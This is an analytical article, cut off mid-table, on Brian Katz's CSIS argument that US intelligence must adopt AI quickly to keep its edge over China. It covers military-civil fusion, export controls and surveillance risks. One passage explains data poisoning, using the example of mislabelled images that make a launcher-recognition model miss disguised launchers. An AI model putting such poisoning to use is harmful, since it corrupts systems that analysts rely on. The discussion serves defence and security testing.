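# Brian Katz on US–China technology competition and intelligence advantage

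## What Katz argues

Brian Katz is a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analyst who argued in 2020 and 2021 that American intelligence would lose its advantage over China, and its usefulness to American policymakers, unless it quickly adopted artificial intelligence (AI) and related technologies. He wrote about the intelligence community (IC), the US government agencies that collect and analyse foreign intelligence, including the CIA, which recruits foreign agents, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. When Katz began, scholars had written a good deal about how new technology would affect warfare but relatively little, at least in public, about how it would affect intelligence.

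According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Katz served for a decade at the CIA as a military analyst and team chief, and was a fellow at CSIS from 2018 to 2021. He made the argument described here during that fellowship. He then became a senior policy adviser at the Pentagon, first on intelligence and security (2021–22) and later on research and engineering (2023). He is also a Navy Reserve officer and has served with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. His job there was to build partnerships between technology companies and the intelligence community.

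### The texts and who paid for them

CSIS (2020) announced a Technology and Intelligence Task Force in March 2020, with Katz as its research director. He wrote three briefs for it that year. *The Intelligence Edge* set out the problem in April, *The Collection Edge* covered gathering intelligence in July, and *The Analytic Edge* covered interpreting it in October. The final report, CSIS's *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge* (2021), followed in January.

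Katz alone signed the briefs, and CSIS's standard notice attributes the views in them to the author. CSIS also credits the report to him, but he wrote it on behalf of a task force made up largely of former senior officials. The members CSIS lists include Stephanie O'Sullivan, formerly the second-ranking official in the office that oversees the whole IC; John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA; and Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA. Parts of the report reflect compromise among the members. For instance, they could not agree on where in government to put the IC's open-source centre, so they recommended studying the question.

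Four companies that sell technology or services to the US government sponsored the work: Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and TRSS (Thomson Reuters Special Services). More than a dozen firms, including Google, Microsoft, Palantir and Anduril, also briefed the task force. A reader may fairly infer that the sponsors stood to gain from the conclusion, since the study urges agencies to buy software faster. The diagnosis that culture holds back adoption also suits the sponsors, because it faults the agencies rather than the products.

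None of this shows that the sponsors shaped the findings or that the findings are wrong. Katz also made points unfavourable to vendors. In the July CSIS brief, he noted that suppliers needed to serve the government as quickly as they served their commercial clients. In the 2021 CSIS report, he warned that AI systems can be brittle and opaque, and that agencies in a hurry might never ask why they wanted AI. It is reasonable to give less weight to claims that rest only on what firms told the task force, such as his figures on procurement delay.

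### What an intelligence advantage is

For Katz, a country has an intelligence advantage when its leaders get more timely, accurate and relevant knowledge for their decisions than its rivals' leaders do. The April CSIS brief contains the core of this definition, describing intelligence as insight into foreign actors that gives leaders an edge in making policy. The knowledge therefore has to reach someone who can use it, and even a perfect satellite photograph doesn't help if it arrives the day after the decision.

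An intelligence advantage is different from a technological lead, which means having better technology, and from a military advantage, which means having better forces. Katz said the Baltic and Nordic allies have particularly strong data and expertise on Russia. Suppose Estonia's leaders understand well what Moscow intends on their border, while Moscow misreads how Estonia would respond. Estonia would then hold the intelligence advantage on that question, although Russia has more satellites and a far larger army.

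Katz was more concerned with the reverse case, in which a country can lead the world in AI and still brief its president badly because its intelligence agencies do not use what its companies build. He therefore wrote mostly about adoption, meaning putting a technology into daily use, and much less about invention. He expected the intelligence community to be a "fast follower" of the private sector.

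Under this definition, outsiders cannot measure the advantage, because half of the comparison is what Chinese officials tell Xi Jinping, and they do not publish it.

### The argument, step by step

Katz did not number his claims, but the 2021 report contains an argument with this shape:

1. AI changes how agencies collect, analyse and deliver intelligence.
2. China is integrating AI into its intelligence work fast, and has a structural advantage in doing so, because its civilian and military efforts are joined.
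3. The upper hand goes to whoever adapts fastest.
4. The IC adapts slowly, mainly because of its culture.
5. So, without change, the IC will lose to adversaries and become irrelevant to US policy.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. For collection, Katz pointed to software that sorts satellite images or transcribes and translates intercepted calls. In analysis, he expected AI to rank and summarise the reports in an analyst's queue and to find evidence against the analyst's favoured conclusion. He also expected software to help tailor the daily briefing book to each official's portfolio and calendar. But in the October CSIS brief he wrote that technology would help most with understanding what is happening, while explaining why a foreign leader acts would remain mainly a job for human experts.

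Katz was writing almost two years before the release of ChatGPT, and later events have supported this premise. The CIA now has a tool called OSIRIS that uses large language models to summarise public information and answer analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*.

The two halves of step 5 rest on different premises. The conclusion about losing to adversaries requires premises 2 and 3, because a slow IC might hold its place if China were also slow or if speed did not decide the contest. The conclusion about irrelevance does not depend on China. Katz thought private organisations with commercial data and AI could match much of what the agencies produce, so the agencies could lose their readers to them. He had worried about readers before he wrote about AI. In a February 2019 article for analysts, which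 CSIS lists among his work, he asked whether analysis exists if nobody reads it.

Premise 3 is about how fast intelligence services adapt, but a service that starts well ahead can adapt slowly for years before a faster rival passes it. Katz did not estimate how far ahead the IC was or how quickly the gap was closing, so his argument implies that the IC was losing its lead but not when a rival would overtake it.

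The next sections test premise 2 against evidence about China, then test the two losses in step 5, and finally compare premise 3 with other ideas of an AI race. Premise 4 concerns only the IC.

### Why the IC adapts slowly

Katz found that "the primary obstacle to intelligence innovation is not technology, it is culture." By culture he meant resistance to change, attachment to traditional methods and sources, and fear of risk in buying and using new technology. He found this fear ironic because the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs spies, accepts risk as part of the job, and he held the directorate up as an example to the rest of the intelligence community.

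Katz reached this diagnosis gradually. The obstacles he listed in April 2020 were slow procurement, data that agencies did not share with one another, and the difficulty of trusting opaque algorithms. By July he was also quoting an expert on the "romanticism" that surrounds traditional spycraft. In October he wrote that the greatest barrier to adoption could be the analysts themselves, and in January 2021 he called culture the primary obstacle for the IC as a whole. The commissioners seem to have accepted the finding. The Intelligence Studies Project at the University of Texas, whose director, Stephen Slick, sat on the task force, repeated it in its summary, *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021).

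The evidence behind it is mostly testimony. The task force reviewed the literature, conducted dozens of interviews and briefings, and held three formal meetings. People told its members more than once that the IC had a culture problem, not a technology problem. Such testimony is good evidence of what experienced insiders believed, but weaker evidence that culture outweighs the other obstacles, because it cannot show whether people were cautious by attitude or because the rules required it.

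Katz's clearest example is the agencies' preference for classified reporting. When a policymaker asks a question, they tend to start their own collection by asking an agent, intercepting a call or pointing a satellite. They know where this material comes from and how far to trust it. They are more suspicious of open-source intelligence, which draws on public or commercially available information, and deepfakes have made them more so.

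Katz thought the preference for secret reporting was understandable, because an intercepted message or a human source may be the only way to learn what a foreign government plans to do. But he objected that secret reporting lags behind events, so an analyst who waits for it while discounting good public evidence may answer after the policymaker has decided. He wanted agencies to search their own data and publicly available data before tasking a spy or a satellite.

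The IC could test whether this preference is a bias or sound judgment. The task force recommended forecasting tournaments in which a team using only open sources would compete against forecasts based mainly on classified ones. Katz reported no result from such a contest. He did report that the IC's internal prediction market, which pools forecasts from staff across the agencies, had been more accurate than traditional analysis in head-to-head comparisons. This suggests at least that established methods were not always the best available. Attitudes have shifted since then. The Cipher Brief cites Randy Nixon, a former head of the government's Open Source Enterprise, who argued that advances like OSIRIS had allowed open-source material to become "the INT of first resort" ("INT" is shorthand for a type of intelligence).

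An investment in AI needs several years of commitment, but Katz wrote that intelligence community leaders often hold their posts for only two or three. A leader who starts such a project has to fund it and takes the blame if it fails, while a successor may get the benefit. The mechanism is plausible, but the tenure figure is poorly supported. Katz applied it to managers in October 2020 and to leaders in January 2021, and he cited no source either time.

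Incentives explain this more than attitudes do, and something similar is true among rank-and-file analysts. Katz conceded that a small gain in productivity may not justify the time an analyst spends learning a new tool, and that analysts faced too many tools that did not fit their work. Some of what looks like cultural resistance may therefore be a sensible response to bad tools.

The most concrete evidence concerns procurement. One software firm told the task force that 10 months passed between the award of a contract and the firm actually being on contract. Another said it took 2.5 years to go from requirements, through the task order, to initial delivery. Both figures are interview reports, not measurements, and they can't be meaningfully averaged because they cover different parts of the process. It is also unclear whether these delays were typical or among the worst, and both firms had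 an interest in faster purchasing.

The figures fit what Katz wrote in April 2020, that IC procurement tends to take years while commercial innovation makes the technology outdated in months. He accepted that part of the delay comes from real security and testing needs. The bigger weakness in the evidence is that neither figure has a Chinese counterpart. Until somebody knows how long China's Ministry of State Security waits for its software, 2.5 years is weak evidence that the IC is slower than its Chinese rival.

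Some facts in Katz's own texts are also hard to reconcile with a mainly cultural explanation. A company can hire crowds of strangers to label the examples an AI system learns from, but the IC cannot show strangers classified images. Cleared staff therefore do most of the labelling by hand, and no change of attitude would remove that constraint. The 2021 report also identifies adversaries' countermeasures as perhaps the greatest obstacle to intelligence collection, which does not fit easily with the headline finding.

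Katz did credit the IC with leading the federal government in adopting cloud computing, and he thought the agencies had proved during the Covid-19 pandemic that they could break down barriers when they had to. He took this as a sign that the culture can change. It also fits a less flattering reading of his thesis, in which agencies move quickly once the need is clear and had not yet seen enough in AI to justify the effort.

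### The best intelligence, with old tools

In the same passage of the 2021 report, Katz called the IC "the global gold standard in intelligence" and said it was entering the year "flatly behind the technology curve." Both can be true if the quality of its intelligence does not depend on up-to-date software. Katz attributed that quality to costly collection systems that few others possess and to analysts with long experience of their subjects. Until then the IC had managed its core work without widespread use of AI, but he argued that it could not go on doing so as data grew beyond what people could read and rivals took up the new tools.

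The praise is harder to check than the criticism. It comes from a former CIA analyst and a panel of former intelligence officials, and proving it would require seeing what other countries' intelligence services tell their leaders. On the criticism, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, has since said that the agency is managing more than 300 AI projects and recently produced its first AI-assisted intelligence report, according to *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a conference account by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group. Although that is a lot of projects, the first report came years after Katz's warning, which suggests that AI was slow to reach finished reports.

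## China's claimed advantages in AI and data

Katz's second premise is that China is adopting AI for intelligence quickly and with a structural advantage. He based this on what he called unity of civilian and military effort. He argued that authoritarian governments can combine civilian and military research and steer commercial companies towards military and intelligence uses, which lets them pool money and expertise and perhaps adapt faster when conditions change. To explain why China would move quickly, he quoted Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor who once ran Google's business in China. Lee wrote in a 2018 book that China's "techno-utilitarian political culture" would help it deploy important technologies sooner.

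Katz also expected 5G mobile networks and internet-connected devices to help China. Devices with sensors gather data, and fast networks carry it to analysts and deliver AI tools to the officers who use them. In April 2020 he mentioned only faster distribution and use of tools, and he added faster collection in the 2021 report.

### How the claim changed

In the April 2020 CSIS brief, Katz wrote that "China, Russia, and other rivals will enjoy a structural advantage." He reused the sentence in the "Adversaries" part of the 2021 CSIS report but named only China. He also changed "resource advantage" to "organizational advantage," which fits the argument better because joining two sectors does not by itself create resources.

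Katz only partly narrowed his claim to China in 2021. A few lines later he was again writing about Russia and other authoritarian states, and in the executive summary he still credited "U.S. rivals" in general. His timing also varied, since he wrote in the summary that rivals already enjoy the advantage but in the main text that China "will enjoy" it.

Katz had little evidence that the advantage existed yet. He wrote that China "is betting" that its national strategy, civil-military fusion and political culture will speed up deployment of the technologies. He then wrote that this will give Beijing a distinct advantage in using them for intelligence, which assumes that the bet will succeed.

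His references for these claims were Lee's book, testimony to a congressional commission by the China specialist Elsa Kania, an article about Russian AI, and an interim report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on the technology. He gave no measurement of how much AI Chinese intelligence services were using or how well it worked. This omission is understandable in an unclassified study, but it means premise 2 is a forecast based on Chinese strategy.

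### Military-civil fusion in practice

A Chinese policy called military-civil fusion aims for the unity that Katz described. It joins civilian and military research, industry and data so that each serves the other. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state companies with military ties to make civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence policy, partly so that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, could draw on civilian technology. Chinese leaders needed these decades of reform because the two sectors were not already united.

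*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who sells AI to the PLA. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose founding director, Jason Matheny, sat on Katz's task force. They used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers investigated the 338 that won two or more and sorted them into state-owned companies, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors," companies that do not report state ownership.

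| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more contracts | Reported contract value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Some of this evidence supports Katz. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and two-thirds of them date from after 2010. Among civilian universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven. Some of the work is close to intelligence. iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system.

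State-owned companies took about 63 per cent of the reported value in the table, and 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. So newer companies have entered the market, but the old suppliers still get the large contracts. McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether military-civil fusion had brought in the newcomers, because China's private technology sector grew rapidly over the same years.

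Some vendors are also hard to classify. Sichuan Tengden, classed in the dataset as a nontraditional vendor, sold the PLA a medium-sized combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete military system. But its founder had been a deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. For Katz's purposes, it might be the best example of unity in the dataset, but it is a poor example of civilian technology crossing over to the military, since its expertise came from the defence industry.

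Award notices have further limits as evidence. They leave out classified contracts, which probably include much of the work for intelligence units, and more than a quarter of these notices give no price. The contracts with prices total $535.5 million, a tiny part of Chinese military spending. The notices also concern the PLA, which does its own intelligence work but is separate from the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

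The study does not examine the United States, so it cannot show that China has an advantage. Katz gave conflicting accounts of American companies' willingness to help. In one part of the 2021 report, he warned that the IC could no longer assume that leading American technology companies would support its work. In the conclusion, he wrote that there was no shortage of commercial partners willing to provide the technology. If the conclusion is right, the United States also gets a good deal of civilian help by paying for it. China relies on payment too, and The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes subsidies and tax incentives that encourage Chinese companies to adapt their products for military use.

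### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

Contract awards show who sells to the PLA, but requests for proposals, the notices in which it invites companies to bid, give a better idea of what it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests, also from 2023 and 2024.

Many of the PLA's requests are close to the uses of AI that Katz recommended for American collectors and analysts. The PLA wanted software to translate foreign audio and video as it streams, recognise the voices of key leaders, summarise think tank reports and foreign laboratory research, and write weekly and monthly reports automatically. It also wanted systems that predict social unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. These requests are decent evidence for the first half of premise 2, that China is trying to bring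 AI into this kind of work.

The requests are weaker evidence that the effort is succeeding. A request shows that a buyer wants something, and often that the buyer doesn't have it yet. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the proposals led to workable systems or whether anyone adopted them. Most budgets were small, which suggests the projects were trials. The researchers also found that the PLA was turning to commercial suppliers because its traditional defence companies had struggled to develop the technology. Readers cannot check individual requests, because the originals are no longer online and the researchers withheld the references as sensitive.

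Many of the requests required the supplier to finish within three to six months of signing, while Katz's figure for procurement delay is the 2.5 years that one American firm reported to the task force. The two are hard to compare because the Chinese figure is a deadline rather than a reported experience, starts later in the process, and applies mostly to small experiments. Many requests also excluded companies that had operated for less than three years, so the PLA has its own barriers to newcomers. The PLA probably runs small trials quickly, but nobody has shown that it puts finished systems into wide use quickly, as premise 2 requires.

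### Four kinds of data advantage

The common claim that China has more data than the United States can mean at least four things, only some of which Katz asserted.

A Chinese data advantage could mean that China has more data for training AI models in general. Katz came closest to this claim in April 2020, when he quoted the National Security Commission on AI as writing that battlefield advantage would shift to those with "superior data," along with better computing power, algorithms and other things. The commission did not name a country in that sentence. Katz did not argue that China had the superior data, and he dropped the quotation from the corresponding part of the 2021 report.

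There is good reason to doubt that China has a general data advantage, because data that is useful for one task may be useless for another. Records of a billion mobile payments could help a bank detect fraud but would not help a navy find a submarine. Probasco and colleagues found the PLA seeking data on underwater noise, salinity and temperature, which it needs to distinguish an American submarine from normal ocean conditions. China's large population does not make that data easier to collect.

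Katz did claim that China has an advantage in surveillance data from its own territory. He expected cameras, sensors and biometric systems to make it harder for American officers to work undetected there. This is plausible, because most large Chinese cities have dense networks of cameras that can recognise people by their face or walk. One PLA request was for a system that could store at least five million faces and five million vehicles, and another was for visitor terminals that exchange information with a police network in real time. If the PLA got the terminals, they would be an example of the joined-up effort that Katz described. But this advantage is mainly defensive, since footage from Beijing may expose a foreign spy but will not reveal what the American president intends to do.

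Data stolen from Americans could help with that. Katz warned that AI would strengthen China's espionage against American government and business, but he did not claim that a store of stolen records gives China the lead. The possibility has become more serious since the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, which Probasco and colleagues cite as a sign that China is already monitoring American telecommunications. The public does not know how much Chinese agencies have learned from such material or how much American agencies collect in China, so nobody outside government can say who is ahead.

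The last meaning of "data" is labelled intelligence data, such as satellite images in which somebody has marked every missile launcher. Katz's detailed argument is about this kind of data in the United States. He wrote that the intelligence community has "an overwhelming abundance of data" but too little in a form suitable for training AI. Labelling standards differ between agencies and sometimes within one, and agencies keep much of their data in separate systems that others cannot search. He proposed common labelling standards, shared collections of classified training data, and synthetic data, meaning artificial examples that a computer generates with the labels already attached.

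Katz did not claim that China had solved this problem, and it may well not have. Chinese agencies also have secrets, so they presumably face the same limits on who may label data. The PLA has been asking for tools that label audio and video automatically and systems that combine data from incompatible sensors. According to award notices, a research institute under China Electronics Technology Group won $5.1 million to build a system to combine large amounts of data. This suggests that the PLA has similar trouble with its data. Katz's advice to label and share more would be sound even if China had no data advantage.

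### Where China stood in 2026

The IC's public view of China has become more pointed since Katz wrote. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presents the agencies' collective judgment, mainly about threats over the following year. The agencies call China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). They also judge that China aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

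The agencies wrote that China is driving AI adoption "at scale" with the help of a large talent pool, "extensive datasets," government funding and partnerships abroad. They agree with Katz that China is adopting AI fast, but they give different reasons. They do not mention unity of civilian and military effort, although government funding overlaps with it, and "extensive datasets" could refer to any of several kinds of data. Their judgment deserves weight because they can see secret evidence that outside researchers cannot. But it covers China as a whole, and the use of AI in factories and hospitals does not establish that Chinese intelligence services have adopted it.

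The United States still leads in the AI models themselves. In February 2026, Probasco and colleagues described China as competitive in large language models but behind at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at the time. As of late 2026, the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models may understate the gap.

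A lead of months could still be valuable in some intelligence work. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that has found software flaws missed by human experts and earlier AI systems. A service with early access to such a model could break into foreign networks, or repair its own, before a rival caught up. But a model that is a few months old would usually do nearly as well at translating and summarising documents.

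### American dominance and export controls

Katz also wrote in 2021 that the United States "no longer dominates the global market" in creating technologies such as AI, and that export controls are "ill-suited to sustain national advantage in the AI-era."

Katz's first claim is right if dominance means having no serious rival. He did not claim that the United States had lost the lead, which would be false. His position is consistent with the 2026 assessment, in which China is the nearest competitor and still wants to take first place.

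He argued against export controls because AI technologies are "born open." Researchers publish their methods and companies sell the same products to civilian and military customers, so people in other countries can obtain both the methods and the products. A government cannot easily restrict the export of an idea that has already been published. The argument is strong for algorithms and for models that anyone can download.

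The case for a Chinese advantage is much weaker for the chips that train and run AI models. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and in October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Katz had listed growth in computing power, including graphics processors, as one of four trends driving AI in intelligence. If he is right, a country that cannot buy enough good processors should be at a disadvantage.

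Some evidence suggests that the PLA needs the chips that the controls restrict. CSET researchers wrote in 2021 that limits on semiconductors might hinder Chinese military AI. They judged that the PLA was then spending about as much on AI as the US military. Probasco and colleagues later found that the PLA was seeking chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, which it would have less reason to do if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful. They concluded that relaxing the controls would make it easier for the PLA to develop and use AI.

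Other evidence favours Katz. The PLA also asked for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained them on American hardware. Export controls did not stop DeepSeek from producing models that the Chinese military wanted, and they cannot take back a model already in use. The PLA has a wide range of suppliers, and most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions that McFaul and colleagues identified are not under American sanctions. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul takes the variety of technologies on order as a sign of America's "limited ability to really hammer or constrain" China's military modernisation.

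Organisations under US restrictions still win contracts. One research institute of China Electronics Technology Group won seven, although it is on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations whose access to American technology is limited. The restrictions apply to American suppliers and do not forbid the PLA to buy from the institute, so the contracts do not prove that the restrictions failed. Contract notices do not show whether the restrictions have made the institute's products worse or more expensive, which would be the relevant test.

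The debate over chip controls is hard to settle because measuring their effect requires knowing how good Chinese AI would be without them. American models are still ahead of Chinese ones, which is consistent with the controls working, but the United States was also ahead before they began. Katz's claim looks too broad because he extended a good argument about software to technology in general. He may still be right that controls cannot preserve an advantage for long. The controls are also likely to affect intelligence services less than the companies that build frontier models, because running a finished model for a few thousand analysts takes far less computing power than training a new one.

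## What falling behind would mean

Katz predicted that an intelligence community that failed to adapt would lose to adversaries and become irrelevant to American policy. These two problems have different causes, so adopting technology faster would help a good deal to keep policymakers reading intelligence reports but would do much less to protect American spies in China.

### Losing to adversaries

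In the 2021 CSIS report, Katz expected rival services to use AI to keep American collectors out and to spoil what they collect. The first danger mainly affects human intelligence, which comes from people, usually foreign agents whom a case officer has recruited. He foresaw "ubiquitous surveillance," with sensors, cameras and biometric systems making secret work hard everywhere. According to the July 2020 CSIS brief, this would reach neutral and even allied countries, so an officer could not escape it by meeting a Chinese agent abroad. Katz also worried about "digital dust," the public traces people leave online, which a foreign service can combine with hacked records.

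Suppose an American case officer flies to Shanghai posing as a software consultant, with a passport in a false name. Eight years ago she worked under her real name at an embassy elsewhere in Asia, and Chinese intelligence kept her photograph. It now checks the consultant against its records (the numbers here are invented):

1. An airport camera photographs her, and software compares the picture with a file of five million foreigners. If it wrongly matches one face in 100,000, it returns about 50 lookalikes along with her own old photograph.
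2. Airline and hotel records place nine in ten of the lookalikes somewhere else that day. About five remain, and so does she, because her real name appears on no booking.
3. Stolen phone records show that the former diplomat's phone in Virginia stopped moving on the day the consultant's new phone came to life. If one person in 50 would fit that pattern by chance, the five lookalikes shrink to an average of 0.1.

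In roughly nine such searches out of ten, she is the only person left. The face match alone would not have identified her, because it returns 50 wrong names along with the right one. The calculation treats the clues as independent, which they aren't quite, but several weak clues together can still identify someone when no single record does. Leaving her phone behind would not help much, because a consultant with no phone history also stands out.

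Her agent is in danger too. Once the Chinese service knows who she is, it can search stored footage and phone records for everyone she came near, even on evenings when nobody was following her. Spotting a tail does not protect against a search done months later.

Italian investigators did something similar without AI. In 2003 a CIA team abducted an Egyptian cleric, Abu Omar, from a street in Milan. Investigators found the mobile phones active nearby, followed the calls between them and traced the users to hotels. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence, including the former head of the CIA's Milan office. The team had been careless with its phones, and the investigators knew which street and hour to examine. AI makes it possible to run this kind of search on every visitor, before anyone has committed a crime.

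Katz argued that authoritarian states can protect their own officers more easily because they control internet access and social media. A Chinese agency can presumably have an officer's old photographs removed from Chinese websites, which the CIA cannot do with American ones. But a state that keeps extensive records on its people also creates records on its spies. In December 2020 the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used phone and flight records, some from Russia's illegal trade in leaked data, to identify Russian security officers who had trailed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The advantage Katz described therefore depends on how well a closed society protects its own databases.

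The other danger is to the intelligence itself. Better encryption could leave the NSA with intercepts it cannot read, and forgeries could deceive analysts. Katz noted in the July CSIS brief that analysts used to assume that what they collected was real, even if it was poor or misleading. Deepfakes of images, conversations and intelligence reports undermine that assumption.

Data poisoning deceives an AI system by inserting false examples into the data it learns from. An intruder could, for example, add pictures of missile launchers under striped tarpaulins to a training set and label each one "lorry." The finished model would still recognise uncovered launchers, so it would pass ordinary tests. If China then put striped tarpaulins over its real launchers, the software would identify them as lorries. Katz pointed out that an adversary may not need to break in, because convincing analysts that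 their AI is compromised could be enough to stop them using it.

### Losing the policymaker

Katz thought the IC would become irrelevant if private competitors could use commercial satellite images, commercial signals data and rented AI to match much of its analysis at a fraction of the cost. SCSP (2022) found that private companies could already give officials analysis of breaking events, sometimes before the IC did, and attributed this partly to the companies being better placed to use AI. But SCSP noted that companies can choose work that shows their strengths. Beating the CIA on one crisis doesn't show that a company could cover every country the CIA has to watch.

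Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows the value and limits of open sources. Before dawn on 24 February 2022, Google Maps showed a traffic jam on the road from the Russian city of Belgorod towards the Ukrainian border. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher whose team had already seen Russian armour there in a commercial radar image, posted that forces were on the move. Vladimir Putin had not yet announced the invasion. But the US government had been warning of an invasion for months, drawing on secret intelligence about Russian plans. A policymaker who relied on Lewis would have learned of the attack quickly, but too late to prepare for it.

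In an April 2020 CSIS brief, Katz called the challenge from commercial intelligence "even existential" and thought that whole organisations within the intelligence community could become obsolete. In his October brief, he expected analysts to lose much of their advantage on current events but keep it in explaining motives and likely consequences. The 2021 report returned to the stronger warning, of "irrelevance." The October view is the most convincing, because traffic data and satellite images show movement well but intent poorly. Even that smaller loss would matter, since an official who has made up her mind from a commercial product in the morning may not change it when the classified version arrives in the afternoon.

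### Which harms adoption would prevent

Chinese cameras will record a meeting in Shanghai no matter how quickly analysts in Virginia get new software. American AI could help in limited ways, for example by checking a false identity against the same kinds of records that a foreign service would search.

The worst publicly known American losses in China also had little to do with slow adoption of AI. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed at least a dozen CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012, and had jailed others. Investigators disagreed about whether to blame a traitor inside the agency or a breach of its secret communications, but in either case better security might have saved those people.

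Slow analysis is the easiest harm to fix, because the delay is inside the IC. If an analyst has 400 reports to read and software correctly picks out the 20 that matter, her answer can reach the policymaker before the decision is made.

The problem of forgeries can be only partly solved. Katz thought people would find the next generation of fakes nearly impossible to detect without AI of their own. But the technique he had in mind, the generative adversarial network, trains one program to make fakes by testing them against another that tries to detect them, so a better detector can help produce better fakes. He also wanted agencies to document where their information came from, which may stay effective for longer because it does not depend on spotting flaws in the fake.

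An agency exposes itself to data poisoning when it adopts machine learning, because before that it has no training data to poison. The more its analysts rely on a model, the more an adversary gains by corrupting it.

Katz argued that the IC must respond to surveillance by redesigning its tradecraft as well as equipping it. He recommended trials covering officers' training, cover and methods along with their technology. His advice to search existing and public data first would also put fewer agents at risk. He observed that terrorist groups and rival states had already found, recruited and directed agents without meeting them, a method that would spare the officer in the example a trip to Shanghai, where cameras could photograph her.

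The CIA took a step in this direction in May 2025, when it published Mandarin-language videos encouraging Chinese officials to make contact. But remote recruitment has its own dangers, some of which Katz recognised. An officer who has never met a source must establish that the source is a discontented engineer and not a Chinese counterintelligence officer, and every message between them could be intercepted. The reply is good, but it changes the argument. Redesigning tradecraft requires experienced officers and long trials, and an agency could buy AI quickly without doing any of that work.

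### Delay and haste

Katz complained that the IC counts the risk of acting and neglects the risk of not acting. When an agency approves a bad tool, people see the failure, but nobody will know if it misses a warning that a good tool it rejected would have found. He proposed that managers weigh both risks whenever they consider a new technology.

Others have since taken the same view. Harding argued in *2024 Priorities for the Intelligence Community* that accepting calculated risk is key to gaining an edge over competitors. At SCSP's intelligence summit, David Elsen, a brigadier in the intelligence directorate of the US Indo-Pacific Command, said that failing to adopt AI is riskier than adopting it. This support is not very independent, since Harding directs CSIS's intelligence programme and the summit's organisers want the IC to move faster.

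In the 2021 CSIS report, Katz wrote that urgency "cannot come at the expense of rigorous AI security standards." He proposed an independent centre that would attack the IC's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. He also proposed continuous monitoring after deployment, because a model's behaviour can drift. He worried that agencies in a hurry might never ask why they wanted AI. An agency can only answer that question by testing the tool on the actual job.

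An agency should test how often a model guesses when it cannot answer a question, because a guess can read just like a fact. Suppose an analyst asks 100 questions and the model cannot answer 20 of them. If it guesses wrongly on 60 per cent of those 20, she receives 12 wrong answers that look right. If it does so on 5 per cent and marks the rest as unanswered, she receives one. Both rates are invented, but without the test an agency would not know which kind of model it had bought. A tool that has to draw its answers from the agency's own reports would probably guess less often, but the agency would need to test it to find out how much less.

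Wrong answers do more damage when people trust them too readily, a tendency that speakers at the SCSP summit called automation bias. They also worried that an adversary could poison a system analysts had learned to trust. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, suggested letting analysts experiment freely while keeping unrefined output from policymakers. That seems a sensible way to reduce both risks, provided analysts have time to check what they pass on.

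Civil-liberties objections are harder to settle by testing, because a tool that works perfectly may be the most intrusive. Katz accepted that open-source data contains information about Americans, and that the rules for handling it assume targeted searches, whereas AI is most useful for searching large collections in bulk. He recommended a review to update the rules while protecting individual rights. An advisory panel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence community, later found in a report released in 2023 that commercially available data covers nearly everyone and includes sensitive details that agencies could once get only through targeted collection. Some of the slowness that Katz attributed to culture may therefore result from legal safeguards working as intended.

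Agencies also depend on Congress for their powers. Section 702, a surveillance law, lets them collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, and they collect some Americans' messages in the process. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *House vote puts Section 702 on brink of lapse* that the law came close to expiring that June amid a fight over who would serve as acting intelligence chief. That fight was not about AI, but if the IC lost Congress's trust through careless use of AI, it could lose more intelligence than it ever has because of slow software.

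### What the IC has done since 2021

Katz's recommendations had an unusually good chance of a hearing. Avril Haines co-chaired the task force until July 2020 and became director of national intelligence in January 2021, the month the final report appeared. Katz had addressed its main recommendations to the new director. The report as a whole made more than 100, and four of those bear closely on foreign technology and China:

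| Recommendation | Public evidence since | Did the IC follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Double the posts for collecting intelligence on science and technology by 2023 | The CIA created a mission centre for technology and other transnational issues in 2021, but staffing figures are secret | Unknown |
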